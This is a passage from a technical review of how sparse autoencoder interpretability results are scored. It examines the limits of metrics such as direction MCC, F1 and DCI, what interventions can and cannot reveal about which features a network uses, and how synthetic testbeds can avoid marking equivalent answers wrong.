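where $H$ is the entropy of a latent's importance across features and $\omega_j$ is that latent's share of all importance. A latent that helps to predict only one feature contributes 1, and a latent equally important for every feature contributes 0.

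### Testing the scores themselves

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues tested these scores without training anything. They sampled factors and used formulas they chose to compute the codes, the values an encoder would normally learn. Some of these encoders rescaled or distorted each factor separately. Others mixed the factors linearly, dropped some, duplicated them, spread each one over several codes, or returned random numbers. The factors could be independent, correlated, or functions of one another. Because they knew the right verdict in advance and used no optimiser, any wrong result came from the score itself.

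They ask for four properties, and no score they tried has all of them.

| Desired property | Activation MCC | $R^2$ | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on correlation between factors | No | Yes | Partly |
| Equals 1 exactly when the codes capture every freely varying factor | No | Partly | Partly |
| Does not change when an encoder has extra codes | No | No | No |
| Is near 0 for codes unrelated to the factors | No | Yes | Partly |

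MCC, the score with four failures, is also the most popular. In a review of 62 conference papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI.

**Correlated factors.** Take two factors with correlation $\rho$, and two codes that each add a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the other factor. Each code's correlation with its main factor is

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

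With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 at $\rho = 0.9$, even though the codes are equally mixed in both cases. It approaches 1 as $\rho$ does. In the experiments, activation MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that mixed their factors.

Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ when factors are correlated. But switching to $R^2$ also changes what is being measured, because $R^2$ can't distinguish mixed codes from separate ones at any level of correlation. The "yes" for $R^2$ in the first row also comes from encoders that kept all the factors. When an encoder drops one, as they observe elsewhere in the paper, $R^2$ rises with correlation too, because the probe can partly predict the missing factor from the others.

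**Missing and redundant factors.** In their circuit of temperature, resistance, current and voltage, an encoder that returns only temperature and current loses no information, because the other two can be derived from them, while one that returns only temperature and resistance loses the current and therefore the voltage. Activation MCC is 1 for both because it averages only over the codes the encoder returns. In their experiments, it stayed at 1 even when an encoder kept only one of ten independent factors.

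$R^2$ separates the two encoders but still gives the first less than a perfect score. A linear probe can compute resistance from temperature because the relation is linear, but it recovers voltage only partly because voltage is a product of two quantities. Nonlinear probes should in principle do better, but in their tests these probes detected redundancy only when one factor was a function of a single other factor. When a factor depended on two others, dropping it lowered the score as much as dropping an independent factor.

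DCI disentanglement can miss the complete loss of a factor. A factor that no code predicts receives no importance, so it has no weight in the average. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score tends to 1 for the remaining factors as the sample grows, although with 1,000 samples it fell as they removed factors. Informativeness, the third DCI score, does reflect the loss.

**Extra codes.** One family of encoders gave each factor several codes of its own. Encoders with two codes per factor used the factor's sine and cosine. Those with more divided the factor's range into intervals and switched on one code per interval, much as an SAE covers a circle with many latents. Together, a factor's codes determined its value to within the width of an interval. Activation MCC, which pairs each factor with only one code, still fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while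 DCI disentanglement stayed close to 1.

DCI disentanglement has the opposite fault when every code is a linear mixture of all the factors. The score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, probably because a large set of random mixtures includes some close to a single factor, and the probe relies mostly on those.

**Pure noise.** Codes unrelated to the factors should score zero, but activation MCC uses the best pairing of codes with factors, so it picks up chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues estimate this floor as $\sqrt{2\log m / n}$ for $m$ codes and $n$ samples. They report an MCC of 0.83 when there are half as many codes as samples.

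The figure of 0.83 looks too high. The paper's own estimate for the same case, 10 codes and 20 samples, is 0.48. Correlations between independent lists of 20 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the largest of ten averages about 0.42 in absolute value. A score of 0.83 would fit correlations computed on only four of the 20 samples, the same share that was held out for scores that need a trained probe. The ratio of codes to samples, the paper's warning sign, is also a poor guide, because the paper's formula gives a floor of only 0.03 for 10,000 codes and 20,000 samples, which have the same ratio. High scores by chance are a real problem with a few hundred labelled texts, but a negligible one with a generator that can produce millions of vectors.

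### What carries over to direction MCC

Joshi and colleagues did not test direction MCC. It has the same form as activation MCC, so some of their results apply to it after a change of variables, but others do not.

Overlap between the planted directions inflates direction MCC, but correlation between their activations does not. If the planted directions are perpendicular, the two mixed codes with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ correspond to directions with a cosine of 0.89 to the planted ones, whatever the value of $\rho$. (Correlation can still change which directions an SAE learns, as in feature hedging.) A merged latent halfway between two directions with cosine $c$ has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each. This is the formula Joshi and colleagues derive for a code that sums two factors, with $c$ in place of $\rho$. The merged latent scores 0.71 when the two directions are perpendicular and 0.89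 when their cosine is 0.6. *SynthSAEBench* has nearly perpendicular directions, so the effect there is small. In a testbed that passes its features through a trained network, related features may well end up with similar directions, and merging them would then lower direction MCC only slightly.

Missing features still do not affect the score. There is still a noise floor, but it depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of samples, so generating more data does not lower it. Random directions would score about 0.15 on *SynthSAEBench*, which has 768 dimensions, and about a third on the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues. The floor is much higher in very small testbeds, at roughly 0.6 for 16 features in 8 dimensions. The standard SAE that Song and colleagues trained on such data scored 0.63, so what looks like partial recovery may be little better than chance.

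Spreading a circular feature over more evenly spaced latents would lower activation MCC, because each latent would cover a shorter arc, but it raises the lowest possible direction MCC.

### How direction MCC and F1 part ways

Chanin compared direction MCC and F1 directly in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the scores researchers use on real language models. He trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, covering five designs, each at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose on four of the designs, but on Matryoshka SAEs it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. Direction MCC levelled off or rose gently as L0 rose, and stayed above 0.55. Someone choosing L0 by F1 would therefore usually pick a sparser SAE than someone choosing by direction MCC.

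Chanin attributes the lower F1 to over-firing, since raising L0 makes latents fire on inputs that lack their feature and so lowers precision. He adds that over-firing does not lower direction MCC as long as the encoder can still detect when a feature is present. That condition is unnecessary, because the score's formula contains only directions and does not measure the encoder's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) in which 22 features had a learned direction at a cosine above 0.90, but the matched latents for two of them never fired when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the number of such features rose to as many as 17.

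Chanin makes the same point with a control that shuffles a trained SAE's decoder, so that each latent keeps its activations but receives another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE cannot reconstruct anything properly, but its direction MCC and activation MCC are unchanged because it has the same set of directions and the same activations. On a real Gemma SAE, sparse probing, which predicts labelled concepts from a few latents' activations, scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after. F1 does detect the fault if one matches latents to features by direction and then checks their firing, as *SynthSAEBench* does. The audit describes the match as the "best-correlated" feature; if that means correlated activations, F1 would miss the shuffle too.

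The audit was mainly meant to test whether the scores used on real models agree with direction MCC and F1. Chanin counted a score as valid if it tracked either one. Sparse probing passed. Its rank correlation across the trained SAEs, with four latents per probe, was 0.76 with direction MCC and 0.46 with F1. But it saturates with 16 latents per probe, where almost every SAE detected single planted features with over 99% accuracy while direction MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore keep nearly all the information about which features are present and still have a direction MCC below 0.6.

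Another score, spurious correlation removal, did badly. It measures how much of a classifier's learned reliance on an irrelevant attribute disappears when the latents most associated with that attribute are switched off. With 500 latents switched off, the score's rank correlation with direction MCC was $-0.64$.

This negative agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the audit measures quality by direction MCC. Many children's directions on *SynthSAEBench* are free to tilt, so part of the variation in direction MCC does not reflect quality. Another result mostly avoids this problem. Chanin's hand-built SAE has planted directions and exact activations, but it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal with ten latents switched off, the usual setting. This may be because the hand-built SAE needs only a few latents for an attribute, so switching off the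 rest of the ten causes collateral damage.

### Four cases, seven scores

The table below shows every score on four small examples. In the first three, the learned dictionary is equivalent to the planted one and should score 1, while the fourth is a real failure.

- **Rotated pair:** the planted features share a plane, their activations have rotational symmetry, and the learned axes are 45 degrees away. Latents may have negative activations.
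- **Absorbed child:** the latents are "other dog" and "golden retriever" instead of "dog" and "golden retriever", at constant strength.
- **Split parent:** four latents replace a parent and four children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is.
- **Lossy merge:** one latent stands for two perpendicular features that fire together on 10% of inputs, with independent strengths spread evenly between 1 and 2.

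F1 counts any nonzero activation as firing. If a latent has the same cosine with two features, F1 uses the feature whose activations the latent follows more closely. DCI uses the absolute weights of a linear probe as importances.

| Score | Rotated pair | Absorbed child | Split parent | Lossy merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction MCC | 0.71 (wrong) | 0.85 (wrong) | 0.71 (wrong) | 0.71 |
| Share of features with a cosine above 0.8 | 0 (wrong) | 0.50 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 0 |
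| Uniqueness | 0.50 or 1 (tie) | 0.50 or 1 (tie) | 0.25 to 1 (tie) | 1 (wrong) |
| F1 of firing | 1 | 0.93 (wrong) | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Activation MCC | 0.71 (wrong) | 0.92 (wrong) | 1 | 0.99 (wrong) |
| $R^2$ from a linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 (wrong) |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 (wrong) | 0.41 (wrong) | 0.57 (wrong) | 0 |

Direction MCC gives the same score, 0.71, to two equivalent answers and to the failure. Uniqueness depends on rounding in the first three columns because latents there lie exactly halfway between two planted directions. Activation MCC gives the right result for the split parent only by accident, because it pairs the four latents with the four children and leaves the parent out of the average.

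$R^2$ comes closest, but it is too high for the lossy merge because both features are zero on 90% of inputs and the merged latent predicts those zeros perfectly. On the inputs where the features fire, $R^2$ is only 0.50, so reporting it separately for those inputs would reveal the loss. Separate reporting would not reveal a real error such as two latents rotated 45 degrees from a pair of independent sparse features, because the probe undoes the rotation and $R^2$ is 1 on any set of inputs.

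## Can interventions show which decomposition a network uses?

When two dictionaries describe a trained network's activations equally well, interventions may provide further evidence about which one the network uses. The network's later layers turn those activations into an output, and they may respond to the features of one dictionary and not the other. An experimenter can test this by changing an activation in the middle of a run and observing the output. Such interventions rule out some candidate dictionaries, but fewer than one might hope.

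### Reading and writing in a plane

Suppose a network's internal state is $h = z_1 a + z_2 b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. Rotated axes fit the data equally well. Now suppose a later layer computes $y = a \cdot h$. Adding $a$ to the state raises $y$ by 1, and adding $b$ leaves it unchanged. These two interventions are enough to show that the later layer reads $z_1$ rather than a rotated mixture of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

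They don't show which direction belongs to $z_1$. Adding $a+b$ or $a-3b$ also raises $y$ by exactly 1, and each of these directions is part of a complete dictionary, because for any number $t$

$$z_1 a + z_2 b = z_1 (a + t b) + (z_2 - t z_1)\, b$$

The same identity let a child feature tilt towards its parent. At $t = 1$ the direction MCC is again 0.85, although the first latent's activation is still $z_1$, the quantity the output depends on.

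Further criteria can pick a value of $t$, but different criteria may pick different values. If we require the two activations to be independent, $t$ must be 0. If the planted activations had a correlation of 0.6, the same requirement would give $t = 0.6$, and the corresponding direction would be the one in which typical inputs move as $z_1$ rises. But the shortest change that raises $y$ by 1 would still be $a$.

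We can learn more from an intervention if another part of the network reads $b$. Adding $a + tb$ then changes what that part reads by $t$, so the first output changes alone only when $t = 0$. To determine the direction for writing one feature, we therefore need to know what the network reads for the others.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply a similar argument to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's state to change its behaviour. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the state, then adding any $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$ to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged to first order. But $J$ varies with the input, and their definition counts two steering vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same output on every input. A direction may have no effect on the output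 for one input but change it for another, so the set of vectors that can be added without changing the output on any input may be much smaller than their proof suggests.

In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector barely changed its effect on traits such as politeness. This is weak evidence that steering can't identify a unique direction, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly overlaps with any particular direction the network uses.

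### Copying part of a state

Researchers more often copy activations than add vectors. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the network on one input and replace part of its state with the value from a second input. Suppose the two states differ by $\Delta$, and the output's gradient is $w$, the direction the output reads. Copying only the component along a unit direction $d$ changes the output, to first order, by

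$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Here $d$ determines both what to read from the second input and where to write it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) work through a case with $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$ in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

| What the experimenter copies | Change in output |
|---|---|
| The whole state | 1 |
| The component along $(1,0)$, where the inputs differ | 1 |
| The component along $(1,1)$, which the output reads | 1 |
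| The component along the direction halfway between them | 1.21 |

The test ranks the direction along which the state changes and the direction that matters to the output equally, and it ranks a direction halfway between them higher. Copying along the halfway direction moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, even though the two inputs have the same value on that coordinate.

The effect is clearer if $w = (0,1)$, so that the output does not depend on the difference between the inputs. Copying the whole state then does not change the output, but copying along the halfway direction changes it by 0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, in which a direction combines a part that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but does not normally vary.

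Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect tend to have this problem. The best known is distributed alignment search, which trains the direction so that copying along it produces the second input's answer. On the benchmark CausalGym, its score is typically two to three times that of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, and most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a method has found the feature the network uses.

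### Many explanations that pass

A full explanation specifies every intermediate variable of an algorithm and where the network represents each one, so it has to pass more tests than a single direction. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation passes those tests. They trained networks on logic gates and kept the networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations.

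Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR on their own. For each circuit, they listed the logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its variables. They copied those neurons' values from the run on one input into the run on another and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy.

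The first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each. The second search tested two algorithms, and both reached 100% accuracy, in 159 placements altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

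These counts overstate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56, that passed the second test. Two of them are

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lnot\big((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big)$$

The first two formulas use the same neurons for the same distinctions and differ only in which value counts as true, much like flipping the sign of a latent. The other two are related in the same way and add a redundant check to the first two.

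Many of the circuit interpretations also look like artefacts of forcing activations into two values. In one circuit, the same neuron can be read as "not both" or "neither", depending on the threshold. Its activation probably has three levels, depending on how many inputs are true. But a real ambiguity remains, because the variable $A \lor B$ can be assigned to either of two neurons, and both assignments pass every test.

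The tests become even weaker if the variables may be encoded in any way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that for any network and any algorithm, some nonlinear map matches the two perfectly, under fairly mild conditions. They also fitted such maps to untrained language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. As with nonlinear ICA, a perfect score means little until the experimenter restricts the map. However, models that had trained for longer needed simpler maps.

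### Alternatives in pretrained models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same task to look for alternative circuits in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing any connection in the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each chooses the right name every time when the rest of the network is switched off.

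This doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Yet all but 96 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. So either those 96 matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when other parts of the network are turned off. Running a circuit alone shows only that the network's weights can do the task that way, not that they normally do.

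In a November 2026 study, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three pretrained models, each with between one and two billion parameters, questions that take two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar), the model first has to identify Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the first step alone, such as who the main character is, while the rest of the network kept running. The study covered 32 combinations of model and question. In 28 of them, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" for the Lion King question or "France" when asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is.

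Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference for the right answer was weak, and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong. This contrast is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing one model's results, and the two groups also involved different questions.

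Simple addition would produce the same pattern. If the neurons' effects were purely additive, two non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer only when the full group's effect was more than twice the model's original preference. In the experiment the effects were nearly additive, though a subset's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. So when the original preference is weak, more alternative subsets can change the answer. Two such subsets could be halves of one mechanism, each strong enough by itself.

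The result also depends on the kind of intervention. When Yavuz set 12 neurons of a smaller model to zero on questions about capital cities, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level on every question, so the output depended on them even though they carried no information specific to the city.

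### Changing the weights without changing the function

Some freedoms lie beyond any test of behaviour, because they concern only how the weights are written down. Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, provides a simple example. An attention head multiplies one word's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q$, and another's by $W_K$ to get a key $k$. The score $q \cdot k$ determines how much information passes between them. For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, we can replace

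$$W_Q \to \Lambda W_Q, \qquad W_K \to \Lambda^{-\top} W_K$$

and every score stays the same, since $(\Lambda q) \cdot (\Lambda^{-\top} k) = q \cdot k$.

Suppose two keys are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which have a cosine of 0.71. If we multiply every key's second coordinate by 10 and divide every query's second coordinate by 10, the keys become $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$, with a cosine of 0.10. This doesn't change the model's output on any input.

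Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim about a model must not depend on such a choice. If a statement is true of one set of weights but false of another that computes the same function, it describes the weights rather than the function. Angles between keys fail this requirement, as does any direction MCC measured among keys. Training an SAE on keys also depends on the choice. One can transform the SAE's dictionary along with the keys so that all its activations stay the same, but the squared error then weights the coordinates differently, so training may favour a different dictionary.

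The objection applies to angles between keys, but not to angles in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Changing the query and key matrices in this way leaves the residual stream unchanged. In many current models, attention also rotates pairs of query and key coordinates according to each word's position, which leaves fewer choices of $\Lambda$. But one can still scale each pair separately, so cosines between keys remain arbitrary.

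When coordinates change by a matrix $A$, a vector $v$ added to the state becomes $Av$, whereas a probe $w$ that reads the state becomes $A^{-\top}w$. The product $w \cdot v$ stays the same, but Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn probes into steering vectors consistently under all such changes. To be consistent, a rule needs an agreed way to measure lengths and angles. In the plane, choosing $a$ as the direction to write because it is the shortest depends on how we measure length. Copying the whole key from another input does not, and it has the same effect whichever version of the weights we use.

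One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a real fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who wants to generalise from the geometry has to show that it is stable across training runs.

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled the queries and keys in a text classifier without changing its predictions, then removed the attention heads with the smallest gradients from both the original and the rescaled version. The two versions lost different heads and ended up with accuracies of 51% and 95%. But in eight public models, the query and key weights were already close to balanced in size, and factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance them. Large imbalances may therefore be uncommon unless someone introduces them, although Kim notes that some tools for compressing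 models do rescale weights.

### A latent that steers but never fires

An SAE latent also reads through its encoder and writes through its decoder, but direction MCC measures only the decoder. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used interventions to test both. A small network compressed 32 planted features into eight dimensions and then reconstructed them, keeping 22 and dropping the rest. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed vectors and matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity.

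To test reading, Bal presented a feature alone, set its latent to zero and measured how much the network's output for that feature fell. To test writing, Bal left the feature out, forced the latent on and measured how much the output rose. Bal then divided each change by the average change in the outputs for other features, to see how specific the effect was.

In the better SAE, the two matched latents mentioned earlier never fired for their features. Setting them to zero changed nothing, even though their absolute cosines with those features were 0.9997 and 0.9998. When Bal forced them to a negative value, the matching feature's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average for one latent, and 203 times as much for the other.

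The network had stored these features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8. The SAE had a latent that pointed along feature 1 and fired whenever that feature was present. Absolute cosine also matched this latent to feature 8, but the latent could never fire for feature 8 because the SAE allows only non-negative activations. Flipping a latent's sign is therefore harmless only if its activation can change sign too.

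Bal describes such features as steerable but impossible to monitor through the same latent. That is true, but the SAE may have another latent that can monitor them. To rebuild inputs that contain only feature 8, an SAE of this kind would normally need a second latent pointing the other way. The audit considers only the closest match, so it doesn't rule one out. The successful steering also needed a negative activation, which the SAE never produces, so it is evidence about the direction more than about the latent.

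The 77% figure in the paper's abstract needs a correction. The abstract reports that, among features matched at a cosine of at least 0.90 in the degraded SAE, up to 77% had latents with no causal effect. In the paper's own results, that percentage is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and only one of the 17 had a cosine of at least 0.90. In a rerun with stricter control of numerical error, 18 features reached 0.90, and three of those had latents that never fired for them.

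Interventions still showed that the shared line carries two features, which its direction alone could not have revealed. Pushing the state one way along the line raised the output for feature 1, and pushing it the other way raised the output for feature 8.

### Which ties interventions can break

The table applies this to rival descriptions from earlier sections, on the assumption that the vectors feed into a trained network.

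| Rival descriptions | Can interventions decide between them? |
|---|---|
| A Gaussian pair and a rotated version | Yes, if later layers read one particular direction, or apply a threshold to each of several |
| "Dog" and "other dog" as the broad feature | Yes, if a later layer responds to one of these quantities and not the other |
| A child's planted direction and one tilted towards its parent | Only if the experimenter also knows what the network reads for the parent |
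| Two features that always fire together with equal strength, and one merged feature | Not reliably |
| Different coordinates for queries and keys | No, because the function is the same |

An experimenter can take the two features that always fire together, add $a$ without $b$, and may well see the output change. But that combination never occurred in training, so training did not shape how later layers respond to the difference $a - b$, and the response may be left over from the random starting weights. The change would show that the network can distinguish $a$ from $b$ without showing that it ever does so.

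The standard generator doesn't provide even this much evidence, because no later layer reads its vectors. An experimenter could add such a layer, but would then have to choose which directions it reads or train it on a task that determines them.

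## How can a testbed avoid marking equivalent answers wrong?

Where interventions can't distinguish between equivalent answers, the experimenter has to find those answers and allow for them in the scoring. It is better to do this before training any SAEs, because afterwards it is tempting to blame every low score on non-uniqueness.

### Auditing one small generator

Suppose a generator plants six perpendicular directions of length one in six dimensions.

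- $e_1$ and $e_2$ each fire on 10% of inputs, independently of everything else, with strengths spread evenly between 1 and 2.
- A parent $a$ fires on 20% of inputs with a strength between 1 and 2. Its child $b$ fires on 5%, only when $a$ does, with a strength between 0 and 1.
- $p$ and $q$ share a plane. On 10% of inputs, the generator adds a random point from the circle of radius one in that plane.

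The method has six latents, and their activations can be negative. The stated criteria are exact reconstruction and the lowest possible average L0. The planted basis has an average L0 of $0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.65$.

The audit begins by listing the changes to the planted basis that leave the data and the criteria unchanged. This has to come first because, as Joshi and colleagues stress, every score already depends on such a list, written down or not. With six latents in six dimensions, each activation is a linear readout of the input, and it is nonzero whenever any feature it mixes is present. A readout that mixes $e_1$ and $e_2$ is therefore active on 19% of inputs instead of 10%. Mixing $p$ and $q$ doesn't increase how often a readout is active, because both are active whenever the circle feature is. Subtracting a multiple of the child's activation from the parent's doesn't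 either, because the child never appears without the parent. So the data determine $e_1$, $e_2$ and $a$ up to order, scale and sign. They determine $b$ only up to adding a multiple of $a$, and $p$ and $q$ only as a plane.

Such a list can easily contain mistakes, so the next step is to build a second generator that produces the same data from a different basis. It can plant $e_1$, $e_2$, $a$, the tilted child $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and the two axes of the plane rotated by 45 degrees. If the first generator gives the parent and child strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the second gives them $\alpha-\beta$ and $\sqrt2\,\beta$. The resulting data vectors are identical, but the direction MCC between the two planted lists is 0.85, so a method that scores 1 on one testbed must score 0.85 on the other. Only a uniqueness theorem can rule out a second generator, so failing to find one does not show that the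 planted features are the only right answer.

After training a dictionary, the experimenter can compare its loss with the planted dictionary's. This separates equivalent answers from errors, whereas direction MCC can score an error above an equivalent answer. The second generator's basis has an average L0 of 0.65, the same as the first's. A dictionary that mixes $e_1$ and $e_2$ at 45 degrees and gets everything else right is worse, with an average L0 of 0.83, yet its direction MCC is 0.90. In generators with superposition, the comparison is fair only if the planted dictionary has an encoder trained for it. Starting a run at the planted dictionary then shows whether the objective pushes training away from it.

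The experimenter also needs the best score attainable at the SAE's width, because the directions that minimize error in a narrow dictionary can differ from the planted ones. With five latents, squared error is lowest if the SAE drops the child, which contributes least. The parent's activation partly predicts the missing child's, so the best direction for the parent's latent tilts about 5 degrees towards $b$. The average cosine is still 0.999, so the shortage of latents can explain almost none of a low score here. On *SynthSAEBench*, the corresponding maximum was about 0.87.

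The score should then measure only what the data determine. For $e_1$, $e_2$ and $a$, that is the cosine between the learned and planted directions. For the child, it is the cosine between $b$ and the learned direction with its component along $a$ removed. For $p$ and $q$, it is the overlap between the planted plane and the plane spanned by the two matched latents.

| Dictionary | Average L0 | Direction MCC | Mean cosine for $e_1, e_2, a$ | Child without its parent's part | Plane overlap |
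|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Child tilted, plane rotated | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $e_1$ and $e_2$ mixed | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the three scores separate shows where an error lies.

The last step is to compute a random baseline, because chance matches inflate most scores. Six random directions would have a direction MCC of roughly 0.6 here, and two random directions would have an average overlap of one third with the plane. Each score needs its own baseline because random dictionaries do better on scores that treat more answers as equivalent.

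Scores that depend on firing need a baseline that fires about as often as the trained SAE. Chanin made such a baseline from an SAE with random weights, tuning its threshold until about 25 latents were active per input. The partly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are a harder test. On real activations, they scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, so a small lead over random weights may be weak evidence of what an SAE learned in training.

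### Do training runs agree?

Another check, which works with or without planted features, is to train the same SAE several times from different random starting points and compare the results.

Paulo and Belrose did this with TopK SAEs that saw the same data in the same order. They matched latents one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. On the small language model Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

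Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss, but this leaves open whether those optima are equally good. If one run has a clearly lower loss than another, the run with the higher loss failed to find the best solution. Equal losses would suggest that the two solutions are tied for best, though two runs can also get stuck at equally poor solutions.

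Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a standard for judging SAEs and report it routinely, since nobody can reuse or check a description of a latent that vanishes in the next run. They measure consistency with the direction MCC between two learned dictionaries. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80, with average cosines ranging from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. The 0.80 is an average cosine, so it is hard to compare with the 42%, which is the share of latents that pass two thresholds. The SAEs also differed in width and in the part of the model they were trained on.

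Song and colleagues base their case on applying Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to two SAEs that reconstruct the data exactly. They argue that training encourages the spark condition through a round-trip property, which holds when decoding a $K$-sparse activation vector and encoding the result returns the original activations. An SAE with no reconstruction error has this property for the activations it produces on its data. But the spark condition concerns every $K$-sparse vector, including combinations that never occur, so perfect reconstruction can't establish it.

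The version of the theorem they quote also requires $K\binom{L}{K}^2$ suitably chosen samples for $L$ latents. Their small experiment, with 16 latents and three active, would need 940,800 samples. They used 50,000, and TopK still reached 0.97 both against the planted basis and between runs, so the requirement is evidently much stronger than necessary.

### When agreement and recovery come apart

Agreement and recovery were equally high in that experiment but differed in others. The table adds results from Wang and colleagues, who compared ordinary TopK SAEs with their ordered variant.

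| SAE | Planted features | Latents | Match with planted basis | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (Song and colleagues) | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TopK (Song and colleagues) | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| TopK (Wang and colleagues) | 100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Ordered (Wang and colleagues) | 100 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Song and colleagues suggest that agreement between runs can serve as a practical lower bound on recovery. The third row is a counterexample, because those runs resembled one another more than they resembled the planted basis.

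They explain the first row by saying that a wide SAE has several good candidates for each planted feature and learns different ones in different runs. This can't be the whole explanation. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of 18 degrees, so two latents that match the same feature this well are at most 36 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.80. The average of 0.77 is lower, so the 80 surplus latents must account for some of the disagreement. The surplus latents count towards agreement between runs but not towards recovery, which averages over only 80 pairs.

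There are four possible combinations, and each suggests something different.

| | Match with planted basis | No match |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | The data and the objective favour the planted basis, or all runs share a bias towards it | The objective favours another dictionary, or all runs share a bias towards one |
| **Runs disagree** | The runs differ in surplus latents, or in ways the score ignores | Several answers are equally good, or the search gets stuck in different places |

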